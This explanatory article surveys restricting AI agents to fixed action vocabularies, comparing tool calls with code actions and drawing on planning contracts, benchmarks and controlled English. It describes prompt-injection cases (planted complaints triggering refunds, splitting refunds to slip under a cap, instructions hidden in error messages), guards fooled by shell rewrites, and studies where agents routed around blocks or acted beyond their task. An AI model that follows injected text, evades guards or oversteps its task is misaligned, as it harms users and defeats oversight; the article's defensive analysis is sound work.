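# Restricting an AI agent's action vocabulary as a safety and specification tool

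## What it means to restrict an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying a supplier, and ordinary software, called the harness, carries them out. *AutoSpec* (2026) defines an agent as a model, a set of tools and a loop. On each pass through the loop, the model receives the current state (the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions), names a tool and its arguments, and receives an observation. The model only produces text. The harness reads that text and carries out the actions it requests, and whoever builds the harness decides which text counts as a request.

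Restricting an agent's actions means letting it choose only from a fixed list of actions whose meanings people have settled in advance, instead of running whatever program the model writes. That list is the agent's action vocabulary. Each action on it, called a primitive, has a name, typed arguments (each must be a value of a declared kind, such as a number or a date) and a stated effect. People who favour short lists hope for clearer instructions and less misuse. But a short list also limits expressiveness, the range of things the agent can do, because nobody can list in advance every action that a useful assistant will need.

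### Tool calls and code actions

A tool call is a request for one primitive, written as a name and a structured set of arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for data. A code action is a program or shell command that the agent writes and the harness runs. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, give a small task that fits both forms: find the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and the area of a square of side 5. As tool calls it takes two requests, roughly like this:

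```
{"name": "circumference", "arguments": {"radius": 7}}
{"name": "area_square", "arguments": {"side": 5}}
```

As a code action it takes one script, here slightly shortened:

```
from stubs import circumference, area_square
print(circumference(radius=7))
print(area_square(side=5))
```

The two approaches differ little for two independent sums, but the difference grows when one step uses another's output. A program can store a tool's output in a variable, pass it to a second tool, and repeat both steps for every item in a list. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) count this as a main advantage of code in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes how an agent limited to one tool call per step has to spread the same procedure over many turns, with the model keeping track of every intermediate result in its context. Most of the 14 models that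 Patel and colleagues tested performed at least as well with code.

Safety depends on the range of instructions the harness has to handle. When a tool call arrives, the harness looks up the name, checks the arguments against their declared types and runs a routine that a developer wrote. A request for anything else fails. If the agent sends a script instead, the harness passes it to an interpreter. The script can call the two geometry functions, but it can also do anything else Python allows, including deleting files and opening network connections, unless a sandbox blocks it.

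The two forms can also be nested. Patel and colleagues' agent submits its script through a tool call named `execute`, whose argument is a shell command. An action vocabulary with a single primitive can therefore allow as much as a programming language, so the number of primitives is a poor measure of how restricted an agent is.

### Contracts

A primitive needs a contract as well as a name and types, because the name and types do not specify what the action does. The contract states what must be true before the primitive runs (the precondition) and what the primitive guarantees afterwards (the postcondition).

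The idea comes from robot planning. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) presented a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. They called each action the planner can use an operator, and described it by its name and parameters, its preconditions and its effects. The operator `push(u,x,y)` models the robot pushing object u from place x to place y, with the precondition that the robot and the object are in the same place. An operator's effects are a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. When the planner applies `goto(x,y)`, which moves the robot, it deletes the fact that the robot is at x and adds the fact that the robot is at y.

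The planner assumes that an action changes only what its description lists. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention to escape the frame problem, which had forced an earlier system to include a special statement for each thing an action did not affect, for example that boxes stay put when the robot drives away. The convention saves a great deal of work, but the planner can't take unlisted side effects into account. Nilsson and Fikes also distinguished the operator, which describes an action for planning, from the routine, which is the program that actually moves the robot. This distinction still matters for AI agents, and someone has to make sure that the description and the program agree.

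PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, turned this scheme into a shared notation for a planning competition. Its manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), uses the example of a briefcase. The action `mov-b` takes two locations. Its precondition is that the briefcase is at the first location and that the two differ, and its effect is that the briefcase and everything inside it end up at the second. The planner must get the briefcase and a dictionary to the office while keeping a paycheck, which starts inside the briefcase, at home. Because the effect of `mov-b` includes the contents, the planner can work out that it must take the paycheck out first. If the effect mentioned only the briefcase, the paycheck would still go to the office, but the planner could not foresee it.

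In automated planning, an action schema has variables for its arguments, and a ground action replaces those variables with particular objects (JuliaPlanners, *Concepts and Data Types*). In these terms, a primitive is a schema and a tool call is a ground action.

Some recent agent designs use full contracts again. *ToolGate* (2026) writes each tool as a Hoare triple, {P} tool {Q}. This notation, from the theory of program correctness, means that if P holds before the tool runs, Q must hold after. For a tool that lists files, P is that the current directory exists in the file system, and Q is that the result matches that directory's contents.

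Most tools in use come with much less. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool has a name, a prose description and a typed input schema. It may also have an output schema and annotations about its behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. In a post on the project's blog, the protocol's maintainers call these annotations hints and warn that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They argue that a proposal that depends on an annotation being true needs a contract, which should be enforced in the runtime or the authorisation layer.

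There is some evidence that programs often fail to enforce the constraints they depend on. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 call sites, places where a program calls a model and acts on its reply, in 40 popular open-source agents. They used AI agents, with human reviewers checking each step, to derive the constraints each call site should have from a description without code, then compared these with the actual code. The programs failed to meet 63% of the expected constraints, and only 5.3% of the call sites met all of theirs. Deciding which constraints to expect is a judgement, and another team might list fewer. But the researchers triggered 38 of the gaps in running systems, and a small fix that enforced the missing constraint stopped all 38.

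### Which actions, which arguments, which combinations

Restricting an agent can mean different things. A vocabulary restriction limits which primitives exist. An argument restriction limits the values that a primitive accepts. A composition restriction limits how the agent may combine primitives in sequences, branches or loops, and which outputs may feed which inputs. An agent can be tightly restricted in one of these ways and barely restricted in another.

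Vocabulary restriction applies the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a component should hold only the authority its current task requires. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise an email and doesn't need to send, forward or delete anything. If the agent has tools for those actions while it reads a hostile message, a prompt injection (text in a document, web page or tool output that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction) can make the agent use them. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority that someone else tricks it into using.

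Iyer and Babu built a filter that hides each risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation, has authorised it. They ran seven models through 240 injection attempts each. With a simpler filter that ignored risk, every model called the targeted tool in 25% of attempts. With their filter, no model called it in any attempt. This follows largely from the design, since a model cannot call a tool that the harness will not run, and it depends on attackers being unable to forge the authorisation. They acknowledge that the filter does not prevent bad arguments to a tool the agent may use, mistakes in the contracts, or dangerous sequences of tools that are harmless alone.

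Restricting arguments rules out only some of the bad ones. A type check rejects "forty-ish" as an amount and a range check rejects minus 40, but neither check establishes that 40 is the right amount. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system that compiles every snippet of an agent's code against an expected type before running it, and states the limit of this approach as "Well-typed is not correct." A snippet can compile and still call the wrong tool among those it is allowed to use.

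The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Ignoring arguments, an agent with twenty primitives has 400 possible two-step sequences and 3.2 million five-step sequences (20^5). If each primitive accepted ten different arguments, there would be 320 billion five-step sequences. A security team can therefore review all twenty primitives in an afternoon without learning what most combinations of them could do.

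Suppose one of the twenty primitives reads a private file and another sends a message to an outside address. A designer could remove the sending primitive, but that eliminates about 724,000 of the five-step sequences, and in nine out of ten of those the agent never read the private file before sending. A composition rule that forbids sending after reading eliminates only the roughly 72,000 sequences that could leak the file. The rule reduces expressiveness about a tenth as much, but somebody has to know to write it, and the harness has to record what the agent has already done.

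The protocol's maintainers make the same point about real tools. They note that whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what else is in the session. They cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three gives an attacker everything needed to steal data. Users often create this combination without noticing, by connecting tools from several servers.

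Blocking unsafe actions one by one may not achieve much. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single experiment and needs replication. The planning community once had a notation for rules over whole plans. The 1998 version of PDDL included safety constraints, such as a rule that a software agent must not delete files that are not backed up on tape. *PDDL papers*, a short history of the language from ICAPS, records that the subset used for the second competition, in 2000, dropped these constraints along with other features that nobody had used at the first.

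The strength of a restriction depends on how it is enforced. Weng and colleagues rank constraints at three levels. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model, and it fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides it. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug. A capability-bound constraint cannot fail, because the program lacks the means to break it, as when the harness never offers the tool. For example, a model can break the rule "Never refund more than $100" if it appears only in the system prompt, but the refund routine can enforce the same limit in code. Of the constraints that programs placed in prompts, 67% were prompt-only.

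### Why restriction can make checking possible

If an agent can write any code, no checker can reject every dangerous program and accept every safe one. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, which is true of any useful safety rule.

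No checker can always tell whether a program will ever refund more than $100. If one could, we could take any program that has no access to refunds and write a new one that runs the original to the end and then refunds $500. The new program would refund more than $100 exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could tell whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

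A checker for code actions can still judge many programs correctly and reject the rest as a precaution, and a sandbox can monitor a program as it runs. The theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer, never passes a bad program and never rejects a good one.

Restricting the form of the program removes the obstacle. Suppose a plan has no loops and every step is a primitive with a contract. If it has ten yes-or-no branches, it has at most 1,024 paths from start to finish, so a checker can go through them all and always finish. It follows each path from the known facts, and at each step it confirms that the preconditions hold, updates the facts with the postconditions, and tests the safety rule. Where a step depends on a value unknown until the plan runs, such as an account balance, the checker has to show that the rule holds for every value the contract allows. The checker can also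 handle a loop with a fixed number of rounds by writing them out one after another. It can't do this for "repeat until the customer is happy", which has no fixed number of rounds. Some designers therefore give their agents a plan language, a small special-purpose language in which the agent writes its whole plan for checking before any of it runs.

The guarantee holds only if the contracts are written in a logic simple enough for a program to decide. The contracts must also accurately describe the routines behind them, so Nilsson and Fikes's gap between operator and routine applies here too. Finally, someone must state the safety rule formally, which Dantas and colleagues call the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into PDDL had the right meaning. If the rule is mistranslated, proving that a plan obeys it does little to show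 that the plan is safe.

### A refund

An online shop's support agent might have the primitive `refund(order, amount)`. The primitive's contract requires that the customer has paid for the order, and that the amount is positive and no more than what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds. It guarantees that the call returns that amount to the customer's card and changes nothing else. A manager types, "Refund Mrs Hale for the broken lamp." Mrs Hale has bought the same lamp twice, in June and in September, each time for $40 plus $6 shipping.

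With free access to the shop's systems, the agent could do many things that someone might call a refund, such as issuing store credit, cancelling the order or editing a balance in the database. With the primitive, it has to produce an unambiguous request like `refund("1042", 40.00)`. Anyone who reads the log can tell which order the agent meant to refund and how much, and the harness can reject an order that does not exist or an amount that is too high.

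The contract leaves open whether the refund should include shipping and whether Mrs Hale deserves it. Both $40 and $46 are valid amounts, and the call doesn't record how the agent arrived at its figure. The shop could add an `include_shipping` argument, which would at least make that choice visible. The designer could also require a reason from a fixed list that includes "damaged", but however many arguments the call had, someone would still have to judge whether the lamp arrived broken or fell off a table in October.

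Removing ambiguity can also cause a problem. The manager's sentence could refer to either lamp, but the agent's call refers to only one. That is an improvement if the agent asked her which lamp she meant. If it guessed, the call may well be wrong, and its precision makes it easier to trust than the vague instruction.

Agents do guess at what an instruction leaves unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,208 prompts covering 69 routine tasks in software operations, such as deleting stale branches. The prompts varied in how clearly they identified the action, the object and the environment. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which agents acted, depending on the model and harness, they changed something they should have left alone or acted more broadly than the task required. Vague descriptions of the object were the main cause of wrong-object errors.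 These agents worked through a shell, so the figures do not measure typed calls directly. But an agent filling in an `order` field still has to work out which order "the lamp" refers to, and there is no obvious reason why it would guess less.

*AM-Bench* (2026), another test of unclear tasks, separates ambiguous information from missing information and records whether the agent asks for clarification. Typed calls probably help more with missing information, because an empty required argument shows what is missing, although a model can always invent a value. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may also answer a call with a request for further input, so the refund tool could return a request to specify which of the two lamp orders the manager meant.

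Restricting the agent's actions also prevents some kinds of misuse but not others. A fraudster who plants instructions in a complaint cannot get this agent to delete the customer database, because no primitive does that, but he may well get it to refund an order that arrived in perfect condition. If the shop caps each refund call at $100, he can try to get the agent to make three $80 calls on a $240 order. Each call satisfies the contract, so catching them requires a rule about the total, which is a composition restriction.

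### Two claims and four questions

The case for restricting an agent's vocabulary rests on two claims. The specification claim is that requests in a restricted vocabulary have fewer possible meanings, so people and programs more often interpret them the same way. The misuse claim is that a restricted agent does less harm when an attacker misdirects it or it makes a mistake. Either claim can hold without the other. A `transfer_funds` action is dangerous even when it is perfectly defined, and a search tool may be harmless even though its description is vague.

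Nine cases bear on these claims. Five are AI agents and agent designs from 2024 to 2026. The other four are older restricted languages and sets of definitions, from simplified English to the catalogue of terms that biologists use for genes. Unlike the agents, these have been used for decades by people with reasons to resist the rules. Four questions apply to every case.

- What ambiguity did the restriction remove? For the refund it was the order and the amount, and not the shipping.
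- What could people or programs no longer say or do? In *MetaAct*, a 2026 system in which a model writes safety rules for a robot-like agent by filling in typed forms, the model cannot write a rule against any failure that the menu of forms does not cover.
- How did definitions change? If the shop's accountants decide next year that refunds include shipping, `refund` keeps its name and every old instruction that uses it changes its meaning. This is definition drift.
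- How did people or programs get round the limits? Three refunds of $80 are one way. A general-purpose primitive such as `execute`, added to the list because the others were too narrow, is another.

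## Tool calls compared with code

An agent that can only make tool calls cannot use an action missing from its list or write a program that combines the listed actions. Researchers have run several experiments to measure how much worse agents perform when they cannot write programs, usually by giving a model the same tasks twice and changing only the form of its actions. These experiments provide much less evidence about the effect of missing actions, because in most of them the list already contained everything the tasks required.

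### CodeAct

In February 2024 Wang and colleagues proposed CodeAct, a design in which every action is Python code. The harness runs the code and returns its output, including any error messages, and the model then writes the next action. Most agents at the time wrote each action as JSON or as text in a fixed format, and each action called one tool.

Wang and colleagues expected code to do better for several reasons besides the ease of combining tools. Models are trained on a lot of code but little of any particular JSON format. An agent can also import existing packages and use Python's error messages to correct its mistakes. The researchers ran two tests on 17 models to find out how much of the benefit came from familiarity with code and how much from combining tools.

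In one test, each task needed exactly one call, so there were no calls to combine. Code was the best format for 8 of the 17 models. A November 2023 version of GPT-4, which later scored highest on the harder tasks, did better with JSON, making 82.7% of its calls correctly compared with 76.7% in code.

The harder test, M3ToolEval, has 82 handwritten tasks in areas such as finance and travel planning. Most of them need calls to several tools. The same GPT-4 model solved 74.4% of these tasks with code, 53.7% with formatted text and 52.4% with JSON. CodeAct's often-quoted gain of "up to 20%" comes from this result and is measured in percentage points over the next best format. The model also needed fewer turns with code, an average of 5.5 compared with 7.6 for JSON.

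GPT-4 went from six points worse with code to 22 points better when the tasks involved combining tools. It was equally familiar with Python in both tests, so the improvement most likely came from combining tools in code. The size of the gain is less certain because the harness stopped every attempt after ten turns, which penalises formats that need more turns. Weak models gained little, and the best open-weight model did slightly better with JSON (15.9%) than with code (13.4%).

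### Fourteen newer models

Patel and colleagues made a similar comparison in August 2026 with 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They used 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard test of function calling. Each task has a request, a set of available functions and the calls a correct answer should contain. A model scores only if it makes every required call with the right arguments. For the code condition, they turned each function into a Python stub, a short function with the same name and typed parameters. The model then wrote one script that imported the stubs it needed.

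They also ran a separate set of 52 chained tasks, in which a later call depends on an earlier one. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model got right.

| Model | 309 tasks, JSON | 309 tasks, code | Chained tasks, JSON | Chained tasks, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 88.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
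| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 98.1 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.4 |
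| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 |

On the 309 tasks, code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The other three scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, all because of the same trivial formatting error. They wrote a backslash and the letter n where a script needed a line break, and Python rejected the script as a syntax error. The prompt had told them to use real line breaks.

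Patel and colleagues call these three models older and conclude that success with code follows model generation. That fits GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which did not have the problem. Across all 14 models, JSON averaged 78.6% and code 77.0%. Without the three that mishandled line breaks, code averages higher, at 82.3% compared with 78.0% for JSON.

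Most of the individual gains are too small to rely on. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly four to five points either side of each score, and only GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra gained enough from code for their code and tool-call intervals not to overlap. Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 1.6 points is a difference of five tasks. Patel and colleagues do not claim that any single model's result is statistically significant. "At least equal in 11 of 14" accurately describes the table, but several of those 11 models could score lower with code than with tool calls on a different sample of tasks.

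Code should have its largest advantage over tool calls on long chains, because each tool call takes a separate turn. Patel and colleagues report that the advantage grows with chain length and reaches 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls, though only ten of the 52 tasks had 13 or more. Across all the tasks, code did better than tool calls for six models, worse for seven and equally well for one. Code was usually faster, taking about half the time for most models.

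A more serious problem with the chained tasks is that the functions did not compute anything. Each was a stub that returned its own arguments. One task asks for the circumference of a circle of radius 7, and then for the perimeter of a square whose side is that circumference. The circumference stub returned "radius: 7", so the model's script had to work out 2 × π × 7 itself before calling the second stub with 43.98. The experiment therefore never tested whether a script can pass one tool's real output to another. Some of the script's advantage may also come from its ability to do arithmetic.

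Large batches of independent calls gave a clearer result. When a task needed up to 70 calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 made all of them in JSON. Its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100, while with code it made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 calls in JSON, so the limit depends on the model and isn't inherent to JSON. Some models also answered from memory instead of using the tools. When asked which countries had the largest populations, they named three without looking anything up. Restricting an agent's vocabulary therefore doesn't ensure that it will use the tools it has.

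### Passing real outputs between tools

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) used tools that return real results. He built a simulated company with 42 tools for things like billing, support tickets and stock, and judged each attempt by the company's state afterwards. Three open-weight models attempted 119 tasks, both with ordinary JSON calls and by writing scripts. Rai registered his planned comparisons before the final test, which limits the scope for picking flattering results later.

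With scripts, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 85.7% to 99.2%, and Nemotron-3-Nano's from 36.1% to 55.5%. Gemma-4-26B's rose from 86.6% to 89.1%, which could be chance. The models also used 70% to 90% fewer tokens, mainly because intermediate results stayed inside the script instead of passing through the model.

But the two agents in this comparison also differed in how they got their tools. The agent making JSON calls was given all 42 tool definitions, while the agent writing scripts searched for the tools it needed. Rai's other configurations come closer to isolating the effect of code, because a small model chose a handful of tools in advance for both kinds of agent. In those configurations, scripts raised the success rate from 82.4% to 98.3% for Qwen, from 86.6% to 93.3% for Gemma and from 56.3% to 67.2% for Nemotron. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. When Rai accounted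 for this, using a score that also counts tokens and time, only Qwen's improvement remained statistically significant.

His most useful finding is that some models do much worse with code when the tool definitions don't describe what each tool returns. In the main test, each stub came with a short description of the result, such as whether it is a list and which fields each item has. When Rai removed only those descriptions, Qwen dropped slightly, from 99.2% to 97.5%, but Gemma dropped from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron from 55.5% to 16.0%. Gemma and Nemotron were then much worse with code than with plain JSON calls.

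The likely reason is that an agent making one call at a time sees each result before deciding what to do next, while an agent writing a script has to name a result's fields before seeing them. If it writes `order["price"]` and the field turns out to be called `amount`, the script fails. Agents that write code therefore depend more heavily on the declared return type, which is a small part of a contract's postcondition. This dependence also makes them more exposed to definition drift. If a supplier renames a field, an agent reading results one by one can probably adapt, but a script written from an out-of-date description will break or, worse, use the wrong field. Rai did not test this, and he wrote the descriptions by hand, so it is unclear how well the ones that real tools publish would work.

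One limit of scripts is that the model can't reason while one is running. In an example from *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a script looks up the coordinates of two places and calculates the distance between them, and the model never needs to see the coordinates. If a result might change the plan or needs interpreting, *HyperTool* has the script stop and return it to the model. On a benchmark of tasks with real Model Context Protocol tools, acting through code raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 15.7% to 25.5%, and of the smaller Qwen3-8B from 9.9% to 20.9%, with no extra training. Training the models to write blocks of code that call the existing tools raised both above 33%.

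### Coding agents with a single tool

Commercial coding agents usually have a shell as well as special tools for reading, searching and editing files. In 2024, SWE-agent's developers reported that their coding agent solved 10.7 percentage points more tasks with purpose-built tools than with a plain shell. Since then, a program of about 100 lines that gives a model only a shell has fixed over 74% of the bugs in a standard test set. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) investigates which arrangement works best.

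One experiment tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with their normal tools, then with a shell and tools for reading files, and then with only `execute_code`, a tool that runs Python or shell commands. The agents attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 bug fixes, three times each. For both agents and both kinds of task, the success rate with `execute_code` was within three percentage points of the rate with the cheapest alternative.

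The single tool made Claude Code 24.6% cheaper on computing tasks and Codex 19.9% cheaper on bug fixes. Claude Code's bug fixes appeared to cost 14.4% more, although the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, which increased its output by about 40%, and it spent a lot on tasks it failed.

Like the `execute` tool in Patel and colleagues' experiment, this single tool restricts very little. The agents could run code under all three arrangements, so even without the editing tools they could edit a file with a two-line script. Removing a primitive restricts an agent only if nothing left on the list can replace it. The experiment provides a lot of information about the cost of different tool sets, but it didn't test agents that cannot run code at all.

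Yang and colleagues could not switch off Codex's built-in patching tool, so they told the model not to use it. In the bug-fixing runs they audited, Codex used the tool 344 times when it was allowed to, and 4 times when it was given only `execute_code` and told not to patch. This is good compliance for a constraint that existed only in the prompt, but no one was trying to persuade the agent to break it.

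### Composition from a fixed list

In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the scripts could do anything an ordinary shell allows, but every task could be completed by calling functions from a fixed list, and the scorer counted only those calls. Rai's 42 tools were also a fixed list. These results support letting agents combine actions freely, but they do not show that agents need unlisted actions.

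It is possible to give an agent one of these freedoms without the other. Suppose that the online shop recalls a lamp and wants to refund everyone who has received one. With two primitives, one that finds orders and one that refunds them, the agent could write:

```
for order in orders_containing("lamp-17"):
    if order.status == "delivered":
        refund(order.id, order.price)
```

If the interpreter supports loops, conditions and variables, but has no imports and no access to files or the network, this program can act only by calling the shop's two primitives. The refund routine still checks its contract every time, and the log still records each order and amount. The shop gets most of the advantages of code without giving the agent a shell. Plan languages work in roughly this way.

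With tool calls, the harness can pause after each refund so a person or another program can review what has happened so far. With code, a loop can issue 400 refunds as one action, and if `order.price` turns out to include items other than the lamp being refunded, all 400 will be wrong. The harness can still intercept each call the script makes, and could stop after a certain total, but someone has to build that in.

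Running scripts in a more general environment adds other risks. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found that replacing individual tool calls with generated programs saved tokens and time but gave attackers more ways to compromise the agent, for instance by planting instructions in an error message that the agent uses to rewrite its program. The practical effect is uncertain. In a small pilot, Rai's injection attacks succeeded in 14.8% of runs with JSON calls and 9.3% with scripts, a difference he attributes to noise. None succeeded when the agent had only about two or three tools, because the tools that the attacker wanted were usually missing. This suggests that what mattered was the number of available tools, though Rai tried only six tasks on one model and wrote the attacks himself.

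A fixed list of actions is too narrow for some jobs. Wang and colleagues show an agent using public Python packages to download a table of data, train a statistical model on it and plot the results. To do that with tool calls, a developer would have to wrap a large part of those packages in advance, and the next user would want a different part. Some newer agents address this by adding actions to their own list. But Wang and colleagues present the data analysis as a demonstration and don't compare the agent with a restricted one. Open-ended actions are obviously valuable in cases like this, but their value for most office tasks hasn't been measured.

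### The same action written differently

Some harnesses include a guard, a model that reads each proposed action and approves or blocks it. Developers normally train and test guards on JSON calls, but an agent that works through a shell might write a hotel booking as `reserve-hotel --hotel Riverside`. The guard then has to recognise that this command makes the same booking as the equivalent JSON call.

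In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used a program to rewrite thousands of recorded tool calls as Python and as shell commands. The program then converted every result back to check that the tool and its arguments were unchanged. On one set of 1,220 actions, the shell version caused four of five specialised guards to block more harmless actions, with increases of 21 to 47 percentage points. TS-Guard, for example, wrongly blocked 29% of harmless actions, up from 7.8%. For the two frontier models tested as guards, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, no error rate changed by more than 3.4 points.

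Three of the four unstable guards judged even the original calls poorly, and they were designed to assess whole plans or histories. StepGuard, the fifth specialised guard, was also trained on JSON, but the shell version hardly affected it, so training on JSON can't fully explain the instability. Still, a guard's score on tool calls doesn't predict how well it will perform with an agent that writes shell commands.

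Demirkiran and Ernstberger eliminated the problem with a forty-line parser that turns each command back into a tool call before the guard checks it. This works because each of their commands corresponds to exactly one call. It would not work on the lamp recall, where the number of refunds depends on what the first line finds, or on shell commands in general. To delete a folder called `old`, an agent can write `rm -r old` or `find old -delete`, or call one of several Python functions. A rule against `rm` blocks only the first. If the harness has a `delete_folder` primitive and the agent has no shell, the guard has to check for only one form.

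### Checking shell commands before they run

Shell commands can be checked without being run. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents a checker that uses the shell to check a command's syntax, looks for the named program on the computer, and compares the command's options with those in the program's help pages. The check typically takes less than three milliseconds.

Althoubi tested the checker on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid examples from a public collection. The rest were invalid, with equal numbers containing a grammatical error, a nonexistent program, a false long option (like `--colour`) or a false short one (like `-c`). The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones.

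All the false alarms came from the options. Grammar and program names have definite answers, and those two checks caught every error of their kind without rejecting any valid commands. The list of options had to come from help pages written for people, and the checker sometimes failed to extract an option that the program accepts. A harness for tool calls avoids this problem because the developer has already declared every argument in a form software can read. When Althoubi had the checker let the most ambiguous options through, false alarms fell to 7.0% and the checker caught just as many errors.

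A false-alarm rate of 7% is still high if most commands are valid. If an agent issued 1,000 commands and 20 were invalid, the checker would catch about 19 of those but also flag roughly 69 valid ones. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when its grammar or program name is wrong, and only warning about suspicious options. His tests used artificial errors, and the few dozen commands he collected from a real model were all valid, so nobody knows yet how many mistakes the checker would prevent in ordinary use.

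It also checks only whether a command can run as written. If the user wants to delete `invoices-old` and the agent writes `rm -r invoices`, the command passes because its syntax is valid and both the program and the option exist. Althoubi assumes an agent that makes mistakes and no attacker, and leaves harm to other safeguards.

In the same paper, Althoubi compared designs for an edit primitive by expressing 640 edits to Python files in different ways. The files were changed slightly before the edits were applied, as might happen if someone else were working on them. After a shift of a single line, edits that named line numbers overwrote the wrong text in 99.1% of cases and reported success. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never damaged a file. If that text had changed, the edit failed and the agent could try again.

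An edit that quotes the text to be replaced and an edit that gives a line number could both be primitives with names and typed arguments. But the harness can check quoted text against the file as a precondition, whereas "line 40" fits any file with at least 40 lines. Even when the file had not been altered, edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, because two functions shared a name. Althoubi's remedy was to refuse any edit without one clear match. This left one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it also blocked many edits that would have been fine. On altered files it completed 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a method that accepted the closest match.

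## Controlled English: Basic English, Simplified Technical English and Attempto

Engineers and linguists were restricting the vocabulary of instructions long before AI agents existed. A controlled language is a version of a natural language with restricted words, grammar or meanings, usually designed to reduce ambiguity. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) lists 100 based on English. Three of them are good tests of whether a smaller vocabulary reduces ambiguity. Basic English limits how many different words a writer can use, Simplified Technical English also limits what each word can mean, and Attempto Controlled English gives every sentence a single interpretation that a computer can work out.

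### Basic English

Charles Kay Ogden, an English linguist and philosopher, presented Basic English in 1930 as a common language for politics, business and science. It has 850 root words, of which only 18 are verbs, such as "put", "get" and "go". Writers replace the missing verbs with combinations of words, such as "put in" for "insert" and "give a move" for the verb "move".

Writers of Basic English can get round its limit of eighteen verbs by using phrasal verbs. "Put", "up" and "with" are all on Ogden's list of 850 words, so a writer who needs "tolerate" can use "put up with". But a learner who knows all three words still can't work out what the phrase means, and has to memorise it as if it were another verb. The count of 850 doesn't include such phrases.

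One of Kuhn's sample sentences in Basic English is about a cameraman who tries to film some women "before they got their hats off" and doesn't "get off the ship" until the police have questioned him. The sentence uses "get" with "off" to mean both removing something and leaving. "Tolerate" and "disembark" would be harder to learn, but each has one main meaning.

The readability researcher Rudolf Flesch attacked Basic English in 1944 for limiting what people could say. As Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson (2016) recount in *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension*, he pointed out that Churchill would have to call Hitler "a very bad man" and describe bombs as hollow balls with a tendency "to go off with a loud noise". Even this parody relies on an idiom, because a reader who had learned only "go" and "off" could not work out that "go off" means "explode".

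Kuhn still gives Basic English the top score for expressiveness, because a patient writer can discuss any topic in it. But the sentences are longer and clumsier, and they rely on a lot of hidden vocabulary. These problems come partly from choosing common words. Wang and Friginal (2025), in *From Tradition to Innovation*, note that simpler, more common English words typically have more meanings, so replacing a technical term with an easy word can make a text harder to understand.

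Ogden restricted the vocabulary and left composition almost free. Free composition was safe in the lamp recall because every primitive had a contract. English phrases have no contracts, and "put up with" means something that none of its words mean.

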